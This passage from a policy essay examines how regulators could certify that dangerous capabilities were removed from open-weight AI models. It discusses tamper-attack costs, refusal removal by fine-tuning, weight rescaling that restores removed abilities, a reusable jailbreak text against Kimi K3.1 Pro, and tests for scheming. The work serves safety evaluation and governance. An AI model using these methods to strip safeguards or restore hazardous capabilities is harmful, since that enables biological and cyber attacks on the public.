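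Two companies about to publish similar models could also use this test as an excuse to leave dangerous capabilities in, each naming the other's model as the attacker's alternative. A certifier could prevent this by counting only models that are already public. It would also have to check that the alternatives offer the same help. A scientific paper costs almost nothing to read, but a reader who can't follow it may get much more help from a model that can explain it.

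The cost of training a new model limits how high a threshold is useful, even if no other developer has published anything. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on 550 billion tokens. By the same formula, training one takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 15,800 hours on one H100, which would cost about $62,000. Requiring such a model to withstand a $1 million attack would be pointless, because the attacker could train an unfiltered equivalent for much less. The limit is higher for larger models. Training one with 32 billion active parameters on, say, 15 trillion tokens would cost nearly $8 million in chip rental, and the attacker would also need a team that knew how to do it.

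The longest attack on the filtered models used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as their original training, so resistance could improve a great deal before it reached the ceiling.

### Why the cost of an attack falls

Attacks on published weights get cheaper over time, because the weights stay the same while the price of computing power falls. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance every year between 2023 and 2025. If that trend continued and rental prices fell to match, an attack that needs $1 million of computing power today would cost about $136,000 in five years and less than $20,000 in ten.

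Rental prices have not followed recently. Sarı found that the median price for a group of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes "high prices, and almost no availability" early in the year. A threshold in dollars would move with this market even if attackers had become no more capable. Certifiers would do better to specify the number of operations and convert it to dollars when judging who could afford it.

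A new idea can suddenly reduce the number of operations an attack needs. Rosati and colleagues needed 280 training steps to restore an ability they had removed from a very small language model, but only 25 when they first rescaled some of the weights, as they did with the *Deep Ignorance* models. This comparison comes from one run on a tiny model, so the elevenfold reduction may not carry over to large ones. But rescaling needs no extra data or training, and once someone publishes a method like this, every later attacker can use it.

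Skill may be weakening as a barrier faster than computing power is, because AI agents can now do much of the work of fine-tuning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small model that had only been pretrained, a test to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on one H100. The agents had to find data, write the training program and choose the settings without human help. Across runs, they worked with four models and seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

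In one run, an agent had to teach a model to write code. Its first training attempt ran out of time, so it cut the dataset to about a tenth of its size and started again. It then found that the model would not load because a file was missing, and downloaded the file. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent. The agent's fees came to $4.62, and Rank and colleagues put the cost of the chip at no more than about $30 per task, so someone who had never fine-tuned a model could have paid for the run.

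The best agent in the March 2026 study raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' finished versions of the same models. The gain overstates how much the models learned, because the original models scored 18.1 per cent without further training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Agents did much better on narrow tasks. One trained a Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's finished version. An attacker who wants to restore a single ability has a similarly narrow aim.

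Progress has been quick. An agent running on a model from September 2025 scored 9.9 per cent on the same benchmark. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports 39.0 per cent for a team of agents that first searches the scientific literature for training strategies. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes another way to improve the results, by turning what human experts know about preparing data, training and evaluation into reusable instructions for an agent. One expert's experience can then help any number of beginners, much as one restored model can.

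None of these agents tried to restore a dangerous capability. They worked on small models with clear target scores and plenty of public data, and someone restoring knowledge of biological weapons might have less clear targets and much less data. A commercial agent might also refuse the job. Open-weight agents, which an attacker could strip of their refusals, did worse in March, when GLM-5 scored 13.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3 per cent. But open models tend to catch up within months, so a standard that assumes attackers lack fine-tuning skills will soon be out of date. Testers should have the best agents available, with the refusals removed.

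### Budgets, tiers and the gravest capabilities

Several proposals could help set a threshold, but none gives a figure for the effort needed to restore a removed capability. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates in dollars what an attacker would spend to find a reusable prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The estimate depends on the price of each query, how common working prompts are, how much they differ from one another and how cleverly the attacker spends. It gives separate figures for an attacker who screens prompts cheaply before testing them in full and one who tests every prompt in full. A certifier could estimate the cost of tampering in a similar way, by multiplying the cost of a training run by the number of runs that attackers with different levels of knowledge would need.

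Rosati and colleagues would certify a minimum number of training updates. This is more precise than a dollar figure, but it doesn't account for how hard it is to find the data or the expert. Özcan and colleagues instead propose release tiers, in which a developer may share a model more openly as the evidence of its safety improves, and should restrict or withhold it where there is a credible threat of misuse.

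A regulator could sort capabilities into tiers by the harm they might do, and set the computing power, data, skill and time an attacker is assumed to have in each tier. A model that might help with small-scale fraud might have to withstand one skilled person with $1,000 of computing power and a week. For a capability that could kill thousands of people, the attacker might be a team of specialists with $1 million and six months. The certifier would have to pay for a test on the same scale, since a failed $10,000 attack provides little evidence about a $1 million one. This limits how high a threshold anyone can verify.

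There is an argument that no finite threshold is enough for the gravest capabilities, such as help with starting a pandemic, because somebody in the world has the resources to exceed it. That person needs to succeed only once, the effort required falls every year, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Casper and colleagues' view that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard supports the claim that any threshold can be exceeded. If the argument is right, a developer should not publish a model when only the effort of restoring such a capability keeps it out of reach. The developer could still offer supervised access or keep part of the model on its own servers.

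The conclusion of this argument is too strong if we ignore the attacker's alternatives. A determined group can also train its own model or hire virologists. If restoring a published model's dangerous capabilities is harder than either of these, publishing it gives the group no new help. A finite threshold can therefore be enough in principle, provided that the effort of restoring the model (R) stays above that of the easiest alternative (A). Cheaper chips lower the cost of both restoring a model and training a new one, so they don't necessarily close the gap. The greater danger is a trick like rescaling, which makes restoration easier but doesn't help someone training from scratch.

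In practice, the argument for withholding is still strong, because nobody has demonstrated resistance close to that level. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attack that used less than $200 of computing power, but training an unfiltered equivalent would cost about $62,000. If a model could help start a pandemic and its developer has no better evidence than this, the developer should not publish the weights.

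## What has been tested before weights were released?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tried to make one of its models as dangerous as it could, then published the weights of the ordinary version. Thinking Machines ran a similar but less detailed exercise on Inkling in 2026, and two government institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 days before its weights were released. These tests are probably the closest anyone has come to a certification test for an open-weight model. They measured how much harm a model could do if it didn't refuse, but they weren't intended to establish whether a developer had removed a capability.

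### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data on dangerous subjects and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed the attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the median price Sarı found for November 2026, that would cost about $8.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The imagined attacker therefore now differs from a rival developer more in expertise than in money.

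The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on the tasks it attempts. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. Then they tried to make it more capable in biology and cyberattack. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task where it was furthest behind human experts. For cyberattack, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

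OpenAI's policy depends on whether a model reaches a level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company had already judged that its closed model o3 fell below "High", so it used o3 for comparison. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests, which measured practical know-how, and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at correcting faulty procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped to run four more tests, on which the model scored about the same as o3 on average.

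The cyber training achieved very little. On professional-level puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general faults, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. This is reassuring about this model, but it suggests that a model with better general skills could do much more damage without extra training in hacking.

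Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one of the other models matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. They didn't fine-tune the other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This made the risk added by gpt-oss look larger than it was, so the conclusion that it added little risk is somewhat more convincing.

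### What the outside reviewers could ask

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to SecureBio, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called urgent.

METR (2025) reports that its role was narrow. It could suggest better ways to draw out dangerous abilities, or extra tests, only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account, and it did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share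 them.

OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so the release decision depended heavily on the fourth, a set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Without the thresholds, nobody outside OpenAI can tell what score would have stopped the release.

OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also excluded an important case. METR notes that the test did not cover a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then publishes the result for others to build on. Yet well-meaning experts like these are among those more likely to publish a more dangerous version.

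### Inkling and its four testers

Inkling is a much larger model, with 975 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company published it on 15 July 2026. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Inkling*, that the company was holding back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives that model's release date as 30 July.

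Thinking Machines tested what the models knew about dangerous subjects and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the dangerous-subject tests again. Based on these tests, it claimed that even without refusals, the models gave no dangerous help beyond what existing open models gave.

This seems to have been a weaker attack than OpenAI's. The company describes training its models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. It also published far less than OpenAI. The model card gives scores for mathematics, coding and refusals, but not for the dangerous-capability tests, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to its rivals or whether it outscored any of them. Willison said the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

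Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research tested for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI tested for help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. Thinking Machines says the testers found either no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. The company does not specify which tester reached which of these two very different findings. Comparing safeguards is of little use when users can remove the refusals from all of these models.

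The company acknowledged that its approach was "not a complete release standard" and left open what evidence should justify moving from supervised access to published weights.

### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

Moonshot AI began serving Kimi K3 through its own website and API on 16 July 2026, and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, only after its release.

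The main test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes gave each model ten attempts, with access to the network from the start.

| | Kimi K3 | Strongest American systems | GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model on cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |
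| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two | not given |

A second test measured how far each model could get in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running its own code on the target, while the strongest systems achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

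UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. One in ten of its attempts on a simulated network succeeded, but that network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this rate probably overstates how often it would succeed against a real company.

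The assessment was independent, unlike OpenAI's and Thinking Machines' own tests, but it covered much less. The institutes tested only cyber capabilities, so their results provide no evidence about biology or chemistry. They used the model that Moonshot was serving, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They report no attempt to fine-tune the model. An attacker with the weights could fine-tune it and might then get past step 17.

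TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence. UK AISI said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it intended to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were out. The joint assessment has an update dated 12 August, more than two weeks after the release, but it still gives results for the served model and describes the release as a future event.

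### A claim to have reduced hacking ability

On 24 October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It planned to publish this model's weights too. Of the large releases described here, this one comes closest to a claim of capability removal, though Moonshot did not claim that the capabilities were gone or would be hard to restore.

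In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report testing the model for FAR.AI about two weeks later. It complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. After the testers bypassed its safeguards with a short, reusable piece of text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent of requests.

This is strong evidence that the model's refusals offer little protection, but weak evidence about whether Moonshot reduced its hacking ability, because a model can agree to every request and still be a poor hacker. To check Moonshot's claim, testers would have to give hard hacking tasks to Kimi K3.1 Pro and to a version trained without the reduction, with refusals disabled in both, and then run a tamper test on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

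### A weak model is not a disarmed one

OpenAI tested gpt-oss and concluded that the model fell short of "High" capability even after training by a skilled attacker, so by that measure there was no "High" capability to remove. This resembles the first step of the Law Commission's proposed test for guns. A court would first decide whether an object had ever been a lethal weapon, and would consider deactivation only if it had.

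This is a good reason to release a weak model, and it may be better evidence than a certificate of removal, since an attacker can't recover an ability the model never had. But it doesn't help with a strong model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach "High", and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

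To limit what gpt-oss learned, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and used only about half as much of several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut in biology data. After similar training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the datasets, so it is poor evidence about filtering in general, but it gives no sign that OpenAI had removed anything useful to an attacker.

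Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining, for instance on the documents the filter had removed, might have made gpt-oss more capable, but they did not try it. That experiment would be central to certifying removal, because training on the removed documents is the obvious way to reverse the filtering.

Capability tests are easy to mistake for tests of tamper resistance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI as "assessing the tamper resistance" of gpt-oss when it found that the model was 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's best closed model on one biology test. That figure measures capability, and a model could have produced it regardless of how well it resisted tampering.

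### Hadley's proposal

In July 2026 Adam Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, proposed that every developer of a frontier open-weight model should try to remove the model's guardrails before release and publish the results. If the guardrails came off and the model was highly capable, he wrote, the right response might be a controlled release or no release. He wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release for which such a test had been published.

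OpenAI had done so eleven months earlier. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss, reported that the refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and measured what the resulting model could do. Thinking Machines' model card also mentions versions of Inkling with the refusals suppressed, but it doesn't give the remaining refusal rate or the work involved. Read literally, Hadley's statement was wrong about gpt-oss and at best debatable about Inkling.

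His case is stronger if he meant a test of resistance, which would record how hard the guardrails were to remove. OpenAI expected to remove the guardrails and did, with what the researchers call mild adjustment of the training settings. In its model card, OpenAI leaves estimates of the cost for later. Neither company showed how much time or money a less expert attacker would need.

For refusals, that number would rarely change a decision. Researchers have removed refusals so often and so cheaply that a developer could safely assume someone will do it again and test the model with them removed, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. Hadley's more useful idea is to attach a consequence to the result. Neither company published in advance a score at which it would withhold the weights. Hadley also wants testers to measure a model's willingness to help separately from how useful its help is, so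 that readers don't mistake a compliance rate of 99.4 per cent for a measure of usefulness.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available. Withholding a model does little good if attackers can already download an equally capable one, but the estimate of marginal risk depends on what the new model is compared with. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* observes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

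Closed models are a poor baseline for judging how much risk an open model adds. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the real o3. A real attacker would probably get less, and OpenAI could close their account. An open model that only equals a closed one may therefore add considerable risk.

Test scores also don't measure price. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A new open model that is cheaper or easier to run could let more people carry out attacks, even if it scored no higher than the last one. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility for this reason.

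The main objection is that every release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound into a large total even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose that a government let developers publish any model that got no more than three steps further through the simulated network attack than the best open model available. Starting from GLM-5.2's average of 11, the limit after *n* releases would be

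11 + 3*n*

After six releases it would reach step 29, beyond the 28.5 of the strongest American systems in July 2026, even though every developer had obeyed the rule. In reality, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, which had come out only the month before.

The baseline changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. The company first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored about three to five points lower on SecureBio's tests. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That finding may well be correct, but the same model would have looked like a bigger advance a few weeks earlier.

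In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for relying on "a moving target" without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The criticism about oversight is slightly unfair, since outsiders reviewed OpenAI's methods, but none had a say in the decision.

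Those who judge releases by marginal risk can reply that a developer isn't responsible for what others have already published. Thinking Machines adds that society adapts, so a model that is too risky today may be safer to release once defenders have prepared. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But they have less time than before. UK AISI estimates the gap on cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The argument is much weaker for biology, where a defence may mean developing and distributing a vaccine.

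The reply works for a single decision about a model that adds nothing new, but not as a policy for a whole industry, because the developers who raise the baseline are the same ones who later appeal to it. Wallace and colleagues accept this and recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that open models cannot reach "High" unnoticed through a series of small steps. A regulator could set a fixed ceiling for each dangerous capability and accept arguments about marginal risk only below it. A developer whose model exceeded the ceiling would have to remove the capability and prove that it was gone, or withhold the weights.

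## Who should certify, and who should check the certifier?

If a developer has to prove that a dangerous capability is gone, someone has to judge the proof. The judge must have the skill to attack the model, the authority to refuse a certificate, and no strong incentive to grant one. Britain gave the equivalent job for firearms to two institutions that already tested guns.

### Certifiers that live on fees

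The London Proof House belongs to the Gunmakers' Company, a guild that received its royal charter in 1637. Parliament set up the Birmingham house in 1813 at the request of the local gun trade. At both houses, gunmakers, dealers and owners pay to have their own guns tested.

The arrangement has some protections against leniency. The Home Office writes the deactivation standard, so the proof masters cannot lower it to please a customer, and they can reject any gun they think falls short. They also have many customers, so offending one does them little harm. An auditor of the most capable AI models might have half a dozen possible clients and could go out of business if it lost one.

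Fees can still give a certifier bad incentives. Officials interviewed by Jongleux and Florquin said the price of deactivating a gun almost doubled in Czechia after the EU tightened its standards. Collectors also valued the deactivated guns less because they could no longer take them apart. Demand for deactivation fell, which hurt the proof houses' profits and made owners more likely to keep unwanted working guns at home. A model certifier that depends on fees could also lose money when its standard becomes stricter, which would give it a reason to lobby for an easier test.

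### Who does the work and who checks it

The European firearm deactivation regulation separates deactivating a gun from inspecting the work. In the version Britain kept, Article 3 also allows only a "competent public authority" to do the inspection, so a private gunsmith cannot certify his own work, even if different people in his workshop do the two jobs.

The European Commission undertook to publish a list of every national body authorised to verify firearm deactivation, with contact details and any symbol the body uses. A police officer who finds an unfamiliar mark on a gun can use the list to identify and contact the body that made it. The list does not show how carefully each body works. The Permanent International Commission, which oversees national proof houses, comes closer to checking the certifiers, since its job, according to the European Commission, includes making sure that each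 country has laws for uniform testing.

### Shopping for a lenient tester

The arrangements for alarm pistols are weaker. A 2019 EU directive specifies what materials manufacturers may use and what obstacles they must put in the barrel. Several forensic experts told Jongleux and Florquin that a pistol built this way would be very hard to convert without heavy machinery and specialised skill, but they were unsure who would check that manufacturers had complied.

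Each member state decides who does the checking. It can choose a proof house, a police forensic department or an outside organisation in any EU country. Prices vary, and a representative of the French national proof house warned that retailers might turn to the cheapest tester, which might apply lower standards. The French house and Germany's national metrology institute said that testers lacked a common test of convertibility and did not share enough information. It was also unclear whether a country could import a model that another member state had declared readily convertible.

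The French proof house had a commercial reason to complain about cheaper rivals, and Jongleux and Florquin describe a risk rather than an actual case of a retailer doing this. But the German institute agreed that there is no common test, which makes the complaint somewhat more credible. Without a common test, nobody can tell whether a tester is cheaper because it is efficient or because it is lax.

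Some of this may have improved since the two institutions complained in the summer of 2019. That was months before the directive's deadline of January 2020, and the directive requires each state to appoint a contact point for sharing test results. But there still does not appear to be a common test. The electronic exchanges that the European Commission describes cover gun transfers and refused licences, not tests of alarm pistols. As late as June 2025, the Council was asking for a review of the alarm-gun standard.

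Developers of AI models could shop around for a lenient tester more easily, since they can send a file to a laboratory anywhere in the world. Without breaking any rules, that tester could run the standard attacks, make no effort to invent better ones, and truthfully report that the attacks failed.

A regulator could prevent much of this by assigning each developer a laboratory and fixing the fee. It could also keep a register of failed tests, so that a developer couldn't quietly take a rejected model to another laboratory. To check the laboratories, it could send each of them a model with a harmless hidden ability, such as speaking Danish, and see which ones recovered it. Any researcher can repeat a test on the published weights after release, so somebody will probably expose a bad certificate, but by then nobody can recall the model.

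### Five candidates

No existing body has everything a certifier of models would need. The table below roughly compares the candidates as of late 2026. Its last column describes a private body that a government would license to issue certificates. No such body exists yet for capability removal.

| | Developer | CAISI and UK AISI | EU AI Office | Private auditor | Licensed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
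| Legal power | Decides on its own release | Cannot demand a model | Can demand access and restrict a model | Only what its contract gives | Could refuse a required certificate |
| Access to weights | Complete | If the developer agrees | On request, backed by fines | If the developer agrees | Could be a condition of certification |
| Expertise | Knows the model best | Strong, especially on cyberattack | Can appoint outside experts | Varies | Would take years to build |
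| Clearance for hazardous material | Varies | Easiest to arrange | Relies on member states | Varies | Could be a condition of the licence |
| Independence | None | From developers, but not from politics | From developers | The client pays | Depends on who chooses and pays it |
| Liability for a wrong verdict | General law on harmful products | Very little | Very little | Mainly to its client | The law could set it |

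A developer's own testers know how the company removed the capability, and they can start work before training ends. But outsiders cannot rely on their results. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework had not promised one. They also pointed out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Developers should supply evidence to an independent certifier, which should make the decision.

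### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the current American arrangements. It told officials to create a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer a model for assessment and, if it qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

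The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) contrasts this with a decision by a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order gives that institute, which includes CAISI, the body that helped to assess Kimi K3, only a consulting role. The NSA can handle secrets, and few organisations know more about hacking. But developers cannot read a secret benchmark before they start work, the way gunsmiths can read the Home Office's published specification.

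The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government keep them from relying on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

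This would make the assessors independent of industry, but less clearly independent of the NSA. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already has contracts with them. A centre that told the NSA its benchmark was poor would be criticising part of its main customer. Funding from Congress through a civilian department would be safer.

The order is a poor basis for certifying removal. It covers cyberattack, the capability developers are least likely to be able to remove, and leaves out biology. It assesses how capable a model is but doesn't test whether someone could restore what a developer removed. Its timetable also depends on a model going first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everyone else, but a developer can publish weights to everyone at once.

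The report that the scheme exempts open-weight models relies on three unnamed people who spoke to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Whatever the framework contains, under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. A compulsory certificate would need another legal basis, most plausibly an Act of Congress.

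### An institute that has to ask

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many advanced models, but it depends on developers to give it access. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did. The reason given was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

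The White House soon withdrew its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies could again share unreleased models with Britain without conflict with their own government.

The dispute lasted only weeks, but it showed that a certifier is weak when it relies on goodwill. The institute had no evident way to insist, and the government blocking it was an ally. Once a developer publishes its weights, the institute can test them without anyone's permission, but by then refusing to certify the model would not keep it out of circulation.

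### Europe's duties for open models

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act exempts developers of most open models from some of the paperwork required for closed ones, but the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Developers of those models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Its power to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, was due to take effect in August 2026.

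Several of these duties and powers are poorly suited to open weights. Protecting the weights from theft means little once the developer has released them, and withdrawing a model doesn't delete the copies people already have. The Office could use its powers to examine a claim that a capability has been removed, but it doesn't certify models, and the Act doesn't require it to approve them before release.

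Some capable open models may escape the stricter duties too. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a third of the threshold. The training time that OpenAI gives for gpt-oss-120b implies a similar figure, if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its capabilities, but it has to act on its own judgement instead of waiting for a number to trigger the duties.

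The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, comes closer to describing a certifier's work. It says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it, but it leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. Mistral AI, one of Europe's main publishers of open weights, was reported in 2025 to have committed to the Code.

### Private auditors and licensed bodies

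The auditors that American companies have agreed to hire by the end of December 2026 could build expertise faster than a government can recruit it. Their position resembles that of METR, which reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss under a confidentiality agreement, with OpenAI deciding what to do with the advice. An auditor can do honest work on those terms, but the public has little way to tell whether it has.

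A licence could improve on this. Under the Common Criteria, commercial laboratories test security products, and a separate certification body, usually backed by a government, reviews their work and issues the certificate. In a similar arrangement for models, private experts would do the testing and a public body would decide whether to certify.

Europe's experience with medical devices shows that licensing a certifier does not ensure its vigilance. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, an officially authorised German certifier, vouched for its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on evidence that they might not comply. National law would determine whether patients could claim compensation.

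To avoid that gap, a law on model certifiers would need to require them to attack the actual weights instead of reviewing the developer's procedures. It should also settle who pays for a mistake. Certifiers would probably be impossible to insure if they were liable for every consequence of a restored model, since one error could contribute to a pandemic. Capped liability for careless testing would still give them a reason to be thorough. Government certifiers are generally harder to sue, and Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

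### The access a certifier needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators and matches them to the wording of the Code of Practice. The levels are meant for all frontier models, but they also help specify what a removal certificate would require.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Use in certifying removal |
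|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, including of versions without refusals or filters | Topics left out of the training data, list of safeguards, summary of internal tests | Can check whether the ability seems absent |
| AL2 | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities behind each answer | Detailed methods of the company's own tests | Can run basic tamper tests |
| AL3 | Examine and change internal activations, and fine-tune towards any objective | Full test reports, contents of the datasets and how the company filtered them | Can design attacks against the particular safeguard |

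A certifier limited to AL1 could not try to retrain the model, so it could not test whether the removal resists retraining. Certification would need at least AL2, and a demanding certificate would need AL3.

Companies have two main objections to giving outsiders this much access. One is that evaluators might leak trade secrets or help someone reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues answer that a company can keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators a controlled interface. For an open-weight release, the objection nearly disappears because the developer is about to give the weights to everyone. The certifier should go beyond AL3 and take a full copy of the weights, since it has to try compressing the model, merging it with others and rescaling its weights.

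Access to training data is a more serious obstacle. To judge a filter, a certifier would want to know how it worked and how much dangerous material got past it. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given evaluators more than the basic information in AL1. A developer may have good reasons to withhold more, such as protecting its methods from competitors or preventing a catalogue of hazardous documents from spreading. A secure system that let the certifier search the data without copying it could address both concerns, though Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to become more efficient and less burdensome.

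The other objection is the demand on staff and release schedules. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. Even 20 business days would be short for certifying that a model can withstand a team that might work on it for six months. The certifier could partly compensate with more people and computers, but finding an unexpected attack also takes time to think. A company that wants its certificate by a launch date will have to hand over the weights well before then and stop changing them.

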